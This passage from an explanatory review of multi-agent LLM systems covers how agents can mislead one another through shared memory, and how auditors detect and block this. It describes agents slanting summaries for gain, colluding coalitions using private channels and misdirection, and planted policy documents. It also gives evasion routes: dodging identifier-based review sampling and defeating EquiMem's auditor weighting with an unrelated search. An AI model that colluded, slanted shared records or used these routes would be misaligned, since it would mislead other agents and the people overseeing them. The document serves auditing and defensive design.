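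An agent that chooses which facts to keep has even more influence. Imel and colleagues gave readers shortened lists and measured the best option's lead among the remaining facts. When the best option trailed by two points, Qwen and Llama chose it 14% and 10% of the time. When it led by four or more, both chose it 96% of the time. Whoever writes a short summary can therefore largely decide the answer without saying anything false, unless readers can tell what is missing, as the earlier disclosure models require.

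Simple rules for choosing facts don't solve the problem. Keeping the relevant facts lets the decoys in, because decoys are relevant. Keeping the rarest facts gave about 97% accuracy with Qwen and Llama in the classic arrangement. But when the supporting facts were shared and the decoys were private, its accuracy was 22% and 18%, and across all arrangements it did no better than choosing at random. A biased agent that knows the rule can also adapt to it, by being the only one to mention its decoy if the rule favours rare facts, or by getting others to repeat the decoy if the rule favours common ones.

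### How sincere jurors can turn a right majority wrong

Selective sharing can reverse a correct decision even when every agent is sincere. *You All Need to Hear This* models jurors who vote for whichever side has more of the evidence they know about. Jurors who disagree with the majority reveal all their evidence for their own side, hoping to correct a mistake, while those who agree reveal nothing.

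In one example, five pieces of evidence support A and four support B, so A is the better option. Three jurors hold three pieces each. Two of them have two pieces for A and one for B, so they vote for A. The third has two for B and one for A, and reveals only the two for B. Each of the others now knows of three pieces for B and two for A, so they both switch. Everyone agrees on B, and the discussion ends with the evidence for A still private. If no two jurors held the same piece of evidence for A, sharing everything would have revealed five pieces for A and at most four for B.

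The paper also works out what happens in very large groups. Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for A and 40 for B, and each juror starts with an odd number of them, chosen at random. Without discussion, the majority is almost certain to be right. With discussion, the result depends on how much each juror knew at the start:

| Pieces each juror starts with | Result of discussion |
|---|---|
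| 39 or fewer | Everyone switches to B and stays there |
| 41 to 63 | The majority switches to B, then back to A |
| 69 or more | The majority stays with A |

The top row is the case described earlier, in which the revealed evidence for B outweighs anything a juror knew about A. In the middle row, a few jurors still support A after the first round. They are now the minority, so they reveal their evidence and win the others back. (The theorem doesn't settle the cases between the middle and bottom rows.)

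The jurors are not strategic and can't reject evidence, but the model suggests two tactics for a biased agent. It could end the discussion after the first round, before the other side has a reason to reply. It could also let its preferred option start slightly behind, because under these rules only the losing side presents its case. A designer can remove both advantages by having every agent reveal its evidence for and against each option, whichever option has the majority.

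### Misread consensus and false memories

Agents may also change their answers because they misjudge what the others think. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 480 cases and asked them to proceed, block or request further review. In one case, a bank considers a $5 million transfer that passes through newly created anonymous wallets, and the right choice is further review. Each agent first decided alone, then read comments that hinted that the group preferred a wrong choice but didn't state any votes. It then decided again and estimated what the others had privately decided.

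Accuracy fell in all nine models, from 78% to 61% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 77% to 29% for Qwen-2.5-7B. In 47% of cases with the Qwen model, at least three of the four agents were right in private and no more than one was right afterwards. Between 56% and 77% of the time, agents were wrong about what most of the others had privately decided. Neutral comments changed accuracy by less than five points in eight of the nine models, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

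The comments were part of the test material, and no agent wrote them to mislead the others. They still show that an agent would need to write little to mislead others. For Mistral-Small-24B, hints moved agents to the suggested wrong answer in 23% of decisions, about as often as explicit recommendations did (22%). A remark like "most of us seem comfortable with this" is hard to prove false and may have the same effect as a false vote count.

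Showing agents the others' recorded private decisions brought accuracy back to within two points of the original level in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Llama-3.1-8B, became even less accurate. The recovery in the other eight is a good reason to record each agent's first answer before it reads the shared store. It doesn't prove that misjudging the group caused the errors, because the recorded decisions were mostly right, so showing them also gave agents the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B misjudged the group least often of the nine models, yet it switched to the suggested wrong answer most often.

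*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a discussion with other agents scripted to promote a false answer. In the most elaborate version, one agent proposes the false answer, another invents supporting details, a third agrees, a fourth poses as an expert, and a fifth expresses doubts before giving in. GPT-5's error rate rose from 18% to 42%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 25% to 75%. The experiment measures the damage a coordinated group can do, but not whether agents would form such a group on their own, which the next section covers.

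The researchers also tested whether the false answer survives in memory by having the model summarise the discussion and then answer the question again from the summary alone. In a simpler discussion without assigned roles, GPT-5 gave up 27% of its originally right answers when asked right after the discussion, but only 3% when it worked from the summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave up 53% and 49%, and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 62% and 85%. A summary can filter out a false claim, or it can preserve the claim without the arguments that might have looked suspicious, so an auditor has to test which happens with the model in use.

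The matching results for the discussion with assigned roles are less reliable. Xu and colleagues report that in this setting GPT-5 lost under 2% of its right answers when it worked from a summary, but also that its error rate was 39%. It got 18% wrong at the start, so the two figures can't both be correct for the same questions.

Larger groups were not always more persuasive. With assigned roles, the effect peaked at six agents, and with nine or more, the error rate was lower than for a model answering alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, well-coordinated group makes the model suspicious, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

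Telling GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first, and to justify any change, reduced its losses in the simpler discussion from 46% to 18%. But models can become too resistant. After training only on examples of resisting false claims, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 38.5% of its right answers even when the other agents supported them. Adding examples in which the group was right lowered this to 1.1% and kept most of the protection against false claims.

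## Telling manipulation from coincidence and honest error

Several agents may give the same wrong answer, or all change course at the same moment, only because they received the same input, but an auditor may suspect that they coordinated. Other innocent faults can look just as suspicious, such as when an agent doesn't voice its disagreement, or when two agents pick the same name for an entry and overwrite each other. Before looking for a culprit, the auditor needs to know how often honest agents would produce the same pattern.

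### Agents that match without a plan

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari asked groups of four agents to decide whether to take part in an activity. Each group did best if a third of its members took part, and the agents couldn't communicate. Each prompt also included an identifier, a long random string unrelated to the task.

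When all four agents had the same identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous. If each agent took part independently with probability 1/3, the chance of a unanimous group would be (1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴, or 21%. At the rates the agents chose, the chance would have been 19% for GPT-6 Sol and 22% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The models appear to have treated the identifier as a number and taken part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range, so agents with the same identifier made the same decision. Identical prompts alone did not cause this. Without an identifier, Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, as 61% and 69% of groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

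The same habit can undermine an audit. When Ezaki and colleagues told Sol to send a random 1% of customer requests to human review, it picked 17 out of 1,008. All 17 were among the 18 requests whose identifiers were in the lowest 1% of the range, so anyone who knew the rule and could choose identifiers could avoid review. When each request came with a random number, each of the four models tested followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. So if an agent picks entries for spot checks, ordinary code should supply the random numbers.

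Shared evidence can also lead agents to crowd onto one option when it is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job left and one chance to send it to a server. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. All nine agents saw a record showing that A, which had been down, was working again. Four of the five models sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs, leaving B nearly idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed 4.88 jobs on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with the best possible probability, the group would have averaged 7.40.

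These agents chose servers at the same moment and couldn't see one another's choices, so a server could sit idle next to a queue of failed jobs without anyone having reserved it. To isolate the cause, the researchers gave each agent a number with no stated purpose. In one version, all nine agents in a group had the same number. In the other, the researchers redistributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one. Sol sent almost the same number of requests to A in both versions (160 and 158 of 216), but completed 5.12 jobs per group when agents had the same number and 7.25 when they had different ones. Gemini also completed more jobs with different numbers, while Claude Haiku 5.5 sent every request to A in both versions.

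An auditor can make a similar comparison with a team's votes by running the job many times with the same inputs, then building artificial groups that take each agent's answer from a different run. If the artificial groups agree as often as the real ones, the agents could have agreed that often without communicating. Ezaki and colleagues did something close to this when they predicted each group's completed jobs from individual response rates. Where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by a mean of only 0.056 jobs.

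Agents may suddenly start to act in unison simply because the format of their status reports has changed. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 17 agents on a circle read a description of the others' positions and chose to advance, stay or move back. Nobody told them to line up. When GPT-5.4 mini received a short numerical summary, its agents lined up in all 12 runs in which their choices pulled them forward, but never when it received a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse when each move was larger, lining up in all six runs with either type of histogram and in none with the summary. The summary also leaves out detail that the histograms keep, so format may not be the only cause.

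Group size matters too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words and score points when they matched. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The group's eventual preference could be a stronger version of its members' preference, appear where members had none, or be the opposite. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Once a group was large enough, it always settled on the same word if it settled at all. The size needed ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. (The largest groups were simulations based on the models' measured response rates.)

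A steady slant in the joint output may not come from any member. A comparison group should have a neutral agent in place of the suspect one, so that it stays the same size as the real group.

### Testing a suspect entry

If a pattern survives these comparisons, the auditor can test the entry that seems responsible. The auditor reruns the job unchanged, then with the entry removed, replaced by a neutral version, or attributed to another agent, to see how the entry influences its readers. Finally, the auditor changes what the agent that wrote it stands to gain and has that agent write the entry again, to see whether its behaviour responds to incentives.

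Suppose the deliveries agent's summary is under suspicion in the supplier team, and the reruns come out like this:

| What the auditor changes | Runs that choose B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Removes the summary | 62% |
| Substitutes a neutral summary of the same records | 55% |
| Keeps the text but names the prices agent as its author | 79% |
| Has the deliveries agent write it again, gaining from B | 81% |
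| Has the deliveries agent write it again, with no stake | 54% |
| Has the deliveries agent write it again, gaining from A | 31% |

The neutral summary lowers B's share by 25 points, so the way the original presents the records matters. The author's name makes almost no difference. The last three rows show that the slant changes with the agent's stake, which makes this strategic shaping. To call it manipulation, the auditor also has to show that the slant makes the store a worse guide to which supplier is better, for example by running the same test on past orders where the better supplier is now known.

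The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) therefore compare every corrected action with a placebo, a replay of the agent's original action from the same point. They began with 143 candidate runs and discarded 40 because at least two of five placebo replays ended differently from the original. Without the placebo, they would have credited many of those chance recoveries to the correction. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing social deduction games, reduces the noise further by reusing the stored responses up to the point where the two versions diverge.

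The auditor also needs enough runs to detect a drop. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 55%. For a drop from 80% to 70%, the auditor needs about 290 runs of each version.

**Removing the entry.** Removal can miss an influential entry if another one contains the same fact. *MemCredit* (2026) addresses this by testing an entry against varied selections of the other entries:

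$$\Delta_i(S) = V(S \cup \{m_i\}) - V(S)$$

Here $S$ is the selection, $m_i$ is the entry, and $V$ measures the result. Suppose two entries both report B's best quarter, and either one is enough to make the readers choose B. Removing one doesn't change the decision, so each seems harmless, but removing both does. If the readers instead choose B only when they see both entries, removing either one reverses the decision, so each seems fully responsible.

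A Shapley value is an item's effect averaged over every order in which the items could be added. In both supplier cases, each entry gets half the credit. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies Shapley values to the steps of an agent's run. Its method recovered a planted joint cause almost exactly (0.44 and 0.45, with a true total of 0.91), but the test used an artificial model rather than real agents.

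Removing an entry also takes away information that the readers need. In *StateWise* (2026), one measure of task success was 80.7% when a key memory record was correct and 45.3% when the record was removed, which was only modestly better than when it was corrupted. A change in the joint output after removal may therefore only mean that the entry was useful.

Replacing the shared data with a neutral version keeps the useful information. An agent with no stake in the decision can write this version from the same records, at about the same length. The auditor should check it against the records, because a slant in the replacement would distort the comparison.

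Changing an entry's stated author helps separate the effect of its content from that of its source. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), agents that had answered correctly by themselves read a wrong draft. GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer 26.6% of the time when the draft was labelled as a teammate's, 25.0% when it was labelled as coming from an unverified tool, and 28.1% when it had no label. With no draft, it switched 1.6% of the time. The draft's content caused the switches, and telling the agents that the evidence took precedence over the draft barely reduced them.

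*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) finds that models give much more weight to a text when it is labelled as their own. In one model, a stated track record also counted for more than stated status. When the study split messages into answer and reasoning, the reasoning alone moved readers more than twice as far as the answer alone. An auditor can split an influential entry in the same way to find out which part persuades.

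Changing an agent's payoff while keeping its evidence fixed can help distinguish manipulation from coincidence and honest error. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that fixed each agent's proposed answer, evidence and initial confidence, then had the agent report its confidence again under different payoffs. When agents gained only from being selected, they reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they repeated their report under neutral conditions. Since the evidence was the same, the payoff must have caused the increase.

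Holding the evidence fixed would not reveal whether an agent slants its work by choosing what to search for. The auditor should therefore run a second version in which the agent repeats its search as well.

If what an agent shares stays the same when the payoff changes, the agent may not have worked out what the payoff favours. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models almost always picked the report with the highest payoff when the instructions listed the payoff of each option, but were much less reliable when they had to infer the payoffs from a description of the rules.

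Role descriptions can also hide an agent's response to incentives. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), groups of Qwen-32B agents that could see their payoffs and had no assigned persona reached the payoff-favoured outcome 88.6% of the time. When agents had a persona or couldn't see the payoffs, over 99% of outcomes were cooperative. An auditor should run the test with the deployed prompt to see what the agent does now, and again with the payoffs spelled out to see what it might do if its role or instructions changed.

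### Measuring collusion in Colosseum

These tests start from one suspect entry. Collusion is harder to isolate because several agents may each contribute a little. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study collusion in tasks where the group's objective is an explicit formula, so they can calculate, without rerunning the job, how well each agent could have done.

In one task, agents divide up software tickets. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours, and after several rounds of discussion it claims one ticket or none. The group gains points for completed and high-priority tickets and loses points for effort and duplicate claims. The other tasks are scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospital departments.

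An agent's *regret* is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same:

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's reward, $x_i$ its choice and $x_{-i}$ the other agents' choices. *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. For example, suppose that P and Q form a coalition in a team of four:

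| Agent | Reward | Best reward available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (coalition) | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Q (coalition) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| R | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| S | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The coalition's average regret is 0.5 and the others' is 3, so the coalition advantage is 2.5. This proves little by itself, because any two agents may do better than the rest by luck or skill. If the advantage is 0.5 when the same team works without a private channel, the channel has raised it by 2.

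The measure works best when a coalition talks others out of good options that are still open, as may have happened to R. It can miss a coalition that claims the best tickets first. If the penalty for duplicate claims is high enough, the others have no better choice left, so their regret is zero even though they have lost out.

Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5, using three sets of questions. They compared its ratings with those of three people on 36 transcripts. The model agreed with the human consensus about as closely as an individual person did. It was most reliable when judging whether collusion had occurred, and less reliable when judging whether agents had planned to influence or deceive others.

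#### What a private channel changed

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without changing their instructions or suggesting a secret goal. For each of 19 models, they compared these runs with runs that had only a public channel. Separately, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

| | No secret goal | Told to maximise their joint reward |
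|---|---|---|
| Models with higher coalition advantage | 57.9% (11 of 19) | 78.9% (15 of 19) |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least one point | 10.5% (2 of 19) | 78.9% (15 of 19) |

The significance tests in the paper's appendix don't support reading the first column as evidence that agents gain an unfair advantage while their messages stay innocent. Across models, the average change in coalition advantage was +0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to +1.19, so it can't be distinguished from zero. If the channel had no effect, each model would be about equally likely to move up or down, and 11 or more of the 19 would move up about a third of the time.

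The collusion rating, however, rose by 0.51 points on average (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71), which is very unlikely to be chance. The typical rise was about half the one-point threshold, so only two models reached it. Private channels therefore had a reliable effect on what agents said but not on their gains.

Even that change may be partly innocent. In one sample message, an agent says which task it wants, suggests another for its partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. This is good teamwork, but a judge may be more suspicious of it when it happens in private.

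GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. In 50 sets of paired runs, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers chose it for this larger test because it had already shown a large effect. Choosing it for that reason makes a false positive more likely, and they present the result as exploratory.

#### Why messages and actions disagree

Across the 19 models, the change in collusion rating did not correlate significantly with the change in coalition advantage. Some agents plan to collude but fail. Kimi K2 agents, for example, gained little from their plans even when they chose first, because they overlooked better options. Other agents may gain without saying anything suspicious, or by luck. Style also affects the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages and its rating didn't change, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more and was more willing to coordinate,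 and its rating rose. An auditor therefore needs to read the messages to catch failed plans and check the results to catch gains made without suspicious messages.

The most damaging coalitions controlled something the others needed. In the hospital task, one agent allocated supplies to all departments. Coalitions that included this agent could serve themselves while the group's regret stayed close to that of honest teams, so a check on the group's performance would not have exposed them. When told to sabotage the group instead, they raised its regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to affect the result and reached their goals less reliably. In the supplier team, the agent that writes the summary everyone loads is in a similar position.

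In a test with Kimi K2, telling the coalition to maximise its joint reward raised its advantage more than telling it to deceive and manipulate the other agents. Searching prompts for malicious wording could therefore miss the instructions that work best.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested three persuasion tactics on the ticket task: presenting a poor choice as good for the other agent, claiming authority, and offering a favour in return. They call the first tactic helpful misdirection and describe it as the most consistently effective, but their averages support this only weakly. Misdirection lowered the coalition's regret in five of nine combinations of model and communication network, the same number as claiming authority, while offering a favour did so in three.

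When misdirection failed, it hurt the coalition less than the other tactics did. At worst, it raised the coalition's regret by about 40%. Each of the other tactics more than doubled that regret in at least one combination, because the colluders ended up claiming the same ticket. Each average comes from only five runs, so the ranking could easily change.

#### What auditing and verification achieved

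In one test of defences, a monitor model read the private channel and posted any suspicious coordination where the whole team could see it. Across 40 paired runs with agents told to collude, this cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, which would include agreements honest agents make to avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues don't report how often it would disrupt honest agents.

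In the meeting task, colluders spread a false claim that one agent was unavailable. When every agent could see an unalterable record of that agent's calendar, the share who believed the claim fell from 8 of 40 to none. The colluders sent about as many false messages as before, so the record caused the drop. Such a record works for claims that someone can look up, such as a delivery date, but not for a judgement such as "supplier B seems more committed".

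Colosseum assumes that the auditor knows who is in the coalition, but an auditor of a real system may not. A team of six has 15 possible pairs, and testing all of them at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 54% of the time if the tests were independent. The auditor should either choose which pairs to test beforehand, based on private paths on the map or shared payoffs, or set a stricter threshold.

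The private channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra discussion. A better comparison would give the same two agents an extra channel that everyone else could read. The tasks involve a single decision, and most teams used copies of one model, so the results provide little evidence about coalitions that build trust over months or combine different models.

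### When a corrupted entry looks like a faulty model

An auditor can also blame the wrong part of the system. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose agents keep putting customer identifiers in reports where they are forbidden. The company retrains the model, but the identifiers come back in the next reporting cycle because the agents are following a document in the shared store that looks like an official policy and calls for them.

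The researchers built 70 such documents for a team of three reporting agents. They then gave 64 confirmed failures to three existing methods that diagnose failures from logs. One attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. Ahad and colleagues argue that auditing the model's behaviour alone cannot separate the two causes, because a faulty model with a clean memory could produce the same logs.

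An auditor should start with the agent's written reasoning, if the log includes it. For 59 of 65 documents, that reasoning cited the document as the authority for including the identifier. It didn't for the other six, and many systems don't save the reasoning at all.

Rerunning the job with entries removed gives stronger evidence. Ahad and colleagues removed entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the job after each removal until the violation stopped. They repeated each run and took a majority vote to reduce the effect of chance. The method found the responsible entry in 21 of the 24 cases where the violation could be reproduced. It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but with so few cases, the actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 20%.

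In the three missed cases, the model continued to produce patient identifiers after the document was removed, apparently because it was following the pattern of its own earlier outputs, which the system had saved to the same store. The auditor may therefore also have to remove later entries that drew on the document. The method can also fail when several entries contribute to the problem, because it removes only one at a time.

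A simpler first check is to run the same model with a clean copy of the store and a different model with the suspect copy. If the violation appears in both models with the suspect store but disappears with the clean one, retraining is unlikely to fix it. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, the planted documents raised the violation rate by 51 to 69 percentage points in all five models, so replacing the model would not have solved the problem.

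Finding the entry still doesn't show why it is there. An outsider may have planted it, an agent may have slanted it for gain, or someone may have uploaded an outdated policy by mistake. If the store records who wrote each entry and what source they used, the auditor can trace it. If an agent wrote the entry, the auditor can then test whether the agent writes something different when its payoff changes.

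## Deciding which entries the shared store accepts

A record of who wrote each entry lets an auditor trace a false one after it has done damage. A designer can also use six controls to keep some false entries from reaching other agents: separate stores, write permissions, provenance, versioning, checks against an outside source, and review before an entry becomes shared. It makes sense to apply them in roughly that order, because the later ones take more work per entry and depend on the earlier ones.

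### Separate stores and permissions

Separate stores prevent shaping through the store, but they also prevent cooperation through it, as happened when Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store. Most designs therefore keep some memory private and share the rest. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe such a design for several users and agents. Two lists, which can change at any time, set out which agents each user may call and which resources, such as databases and tools, each agent may use. Every entry permanently records its creation time, the user, the agents that contributed and the resources they used. An agent $a$ working for user $u$ at time $t$ can read entry $m$ only if

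$$A(m) \subseteq A(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad R(m) \subseteq R(a,t)$$

Here $A(m)$ and $R(m)$ are the agents and resources used to produce the entry, $A(u,t)$ is the set of agents the user may call, and $R(a,t)$ is the set of resources the reading agent may use. If the prices agent writes a note using a confidential contract database, an agent without access to that database can't read the note, even if it is in the shared tier.

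This rule protects secrets but doesn't test whether an entry is true. It can still help clean up bad data. If a company discovers that a search tool returned corrupted figures and withdraws the tool from every agent, the agents can no longer read any entry that used it. Summaries of those entries become unreadable too, but only if they also list the tool.

Full isolation can require more calls to outside resources. When Rezazadeh and colleagues simulated five users with half of their questions overlapping, sharing memory cut these calls by up to 61% at similar accuracy.

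Write permissions limit who can add or change entries. In the supplier team, only the reviewer should be able to write to the review file. This prevents forged reviews, but it doesn't stop an agent from slanting entries it has permission to write. It also keeps agents from correcting mistakes they find in others' entries, so they need somewhere to post objections.

Permissions have to hold on every route into the store. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested their own memory service, MemClaw, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. An agent that wasn't allowed to read another team's entries could still fetch one by its identifier, because that route checked only which customer the agent belonged to. After a fix, all 36 forbidden reads in a repeat test failed. The problem probably isn't limited to one product, since *GateMem* (Ren, 2026), a benchmark of how agents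 govern shared memory, concludes that current agents are far from reliable enough for institutions to share.

### Provenance and versioning

Provenance can show a reader that three notes all rest on one source, but it doesn't block false entries. Margalit and colleagues rebuilt all 50 of their four-entry test chains and correctly identified the writer at every step. But their test program had stated which earlier entry each new one came from, and a real agent may leave that out.

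Summaries are a particular weak point. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads untrusted web content and condenses it into a memory. The summary can keep the suggested action but lose the suspicious wording and the source, so a later reader has no reason to doubt it. The paper proposes that the platform, not the agent, record the source and every transformation, and that a summary never gain more authority than its source had. This interferes little with cooperation, although readers may ignore a useful entry because of where it came from.

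Versioning keeps the old entry when an agent writes a new one. This prevents silent replacement, a risk whenever agents write at the same time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, compares the resulting faults to those of databases that keep several copies of the same data.

A store with versioning still needs a rule for conflicts. MemClaw marks the older of two contradictory facts as outdated, and it did so correctly in all 90 cases in which it had stored both. But a filter for near-duplicates ran first and rejected 206 of 400 writes. Some were true duplicates, but others were probably contradictions, since "X is A" and "X is B" are almost the same text. The check for contradictions should therefore run before the filter. The newest version can also be wrong, since a biased agent could replace a true entry just by writing last. Readers should therefore be able to see what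 an entry replaced.

### Outside checks and review

An outside check compares an entry with something the agents can't change, such as the supplier's own delivery records. It catches false entries but not one-sided selections of true ones, and agents have to wait for the result.

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) screened entries at four points: when an agent writes one, when a search returns it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. In one set of tests with planted misleading memories, groups of agents succeeded on 88.4% of tasks with all four checks and on 65.0% with only the check on searches. With all four checks but no feedback on whether earlier answers had been correct, they succeeded on 67.7%. That feedback came from the benchmark's answer key, and deployed teams rarely have an answer key.

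In another test, removing the check on moves into shared memory lowered success the most, from 73.6% to 60.0%. This suggests that the check is a good one to prioritize when resources for checking are limited. Without an attack, the full system changed success by between −1.5 and +7.0 points, so it reduced performance little, if at all. The system relies on accurate provenance records.

The last control is review, in which a person, an agent or a program decides what becomes shared. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that every store has such a selection rule, even if nobody chose it, and that the rule determines which memories survive to influence later work. They compare four kinds:

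- If the store keeps everything, plausible errors survive.
- Automatic tests favour whatever they measure and can miss poor judgement or dishonesty.
- Written principles that software applies automatically miss anything the principles leave out.
- Human approval can take account of judgement and honesty, but it is slow and reflects the approver's own biases.

By the same logic, a reviewer that passes only entries that agree with the current summary selects for agreement, whatever the truth is.

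Cuadros and colleagues support the argument with records from one system, without a comparison group. Before the system had a review process, three false but plausible entries stayed in its memory until an audit. After review was introduced, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read, so the operators adopted a rule that agents should abstain in such cases. Introducing review also doesn't address older entries that already influence the agents.

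Review can harm cooperation by accepting too few entries, so that agents repeat each other's mistakes, or too many, so that specialists start to think alike and make the same errors.

### The memory game and its bad equilibria

Having the other agents review entries is faster than waiting for a person, but their votes may not be reliable. Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EQUIMEM*, model this as a game in which no agent can be assumed honest. One agent, the *contributor*, proposes an entry, and the others, the *auditors*, vote on it. The contributor's payoff is

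$$u_c = P(\text{accepted}) \times I - D$$

where $I$ is the entry's influence on later searches and $D$ is how easily it can be detected as inconsistent with the store. An auditor's payoff is the entry's fit with existing memory, minus the cost of checking if the auditor checks. The game has three bad equilibria:

- **Approval without checking.** One vote rarely decides the result. With five auditors and majority rule, if each of the other four approves 90% of the time, the fifth auditor's vote matters only about 5% of the time. Checking costs more than it is worth, so everyone approves unread.
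- **Collusion.** If at least half the auditors gain something from approval, they can approve anything the contributor proposes. None of them does better by leaving the coalition.
- **Blanket rejection.** If more than half the auditors lose when the contributor gains influence, they can reject everything it proposes, including true entries.

The first result is weaker than Meng and colleagues state. In their formula, an auditor's vote doesn't affect its own payoff, so rejecting an entry unread gives the same payoff as approving it unread. The model therefore explains why auditors don't check entries, but not why they approve them. For language models, a general tendency to agree could explain the approvals.

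### How EquiMem scores an entry

The method, EquiMem, ignores votes and measures how much a new entry would disturb the store. One version is for memories that turn each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and answer a search with the closest vectors. The score combines two signals:

$$\rho_{\text{detect}} = 1 - \frac{r}{\bar r}, \qquad \rho_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i d_i, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\rho_{\text{detect}} \times \rho_{\text{align}}}$$

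The detection signal compares the new entry's number of close neighbours, $r$, with the average, $\bar r$. An entry in a crowded region would turn up in many searches, which is what a manipulator wants. For the alignment signal, the software picks one pending search at random from each of the $m$ auditors and runs it with and without the new entry. The change in the ranked results, $d_i$, ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. Each auditor's weight $w_i$, between 0 and 1, falls when that auditor submits invalid searches. The store accepts the entry if its score $\rho$ is at least the median score of recently accepted entries.

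Suppose the supplier store records that B often delivers late, and the deliveries agent proposes an entry that lists B as delivering on time. The entry has 4 close neighbours, compared with an average of 10, so the detection signal is 0.6. It changes the prices agent's search results by 0.8 and the contracts agent's by 0.4. Both weights are 1, so the alignment signal is 1 − (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. The score is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, which is below the threshold of 0.55, so the store rejects the entry.

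| Case | Detection | Alignment | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both auditors search as usual | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 | Rejected |
| Contracts agent colludes by submitting an unrelated search | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Accepted |
| Same, with the contracts agent's weight cut to 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Accepted |
| Ordinary entry with 10 neighbours that changes no search | 0 | 1 | 0 | Rejected |

The store keeps an accepted entry's score as a *trust weight* and multiplies the entry's vector by the square root of that score. If an entry with a score of 0.60 matches a search at 0.90, the match counts as only 0.70. That entry ranks below one with a score of 0.90 and a match of 0.75, which counts as 0.71. The weighting works if the search compares vectors by their dot product, but it has no effect under cosine similarity, a common measure that ignores a vector's length.

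Meng and colleagues rely on falling weights to remove colluding auditors' influence, but the third row of the table shows that an unrelated search produces a change of zero, which stays zero at any weight. In this version, lowering a weight can only raise an entry's score. An auditor also loses weight only if its search is empty, malformed or from outside its declared context, so a colluder can avoid the penalty with a valid search on another topic.

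EquiMem's other version is for memories that store facts as links in a graph, such as "mug, located in, cabinet". It checks whether a new link fits the links and paths around it, and whether it connects to paths the auditors are already following. In this version, an auditor's evidence counts in the entry's favour, so lowering a colluder's weight does reduce the colluder's influence.

The last row of the table suggests that the researchers didn't run the formula they published. That formula gives a score of zero to an entry with an average number of neighbours, which would exclude many ordinary entries. In one of the paper's examples, an entry with 1.42 times the average number of neighbours has a detection signal of 0.31, but the formula gives −0.42. For anyone who wants to use EquiMem, the code is a better starting point than the published formula.

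### Benchmarks and attacks

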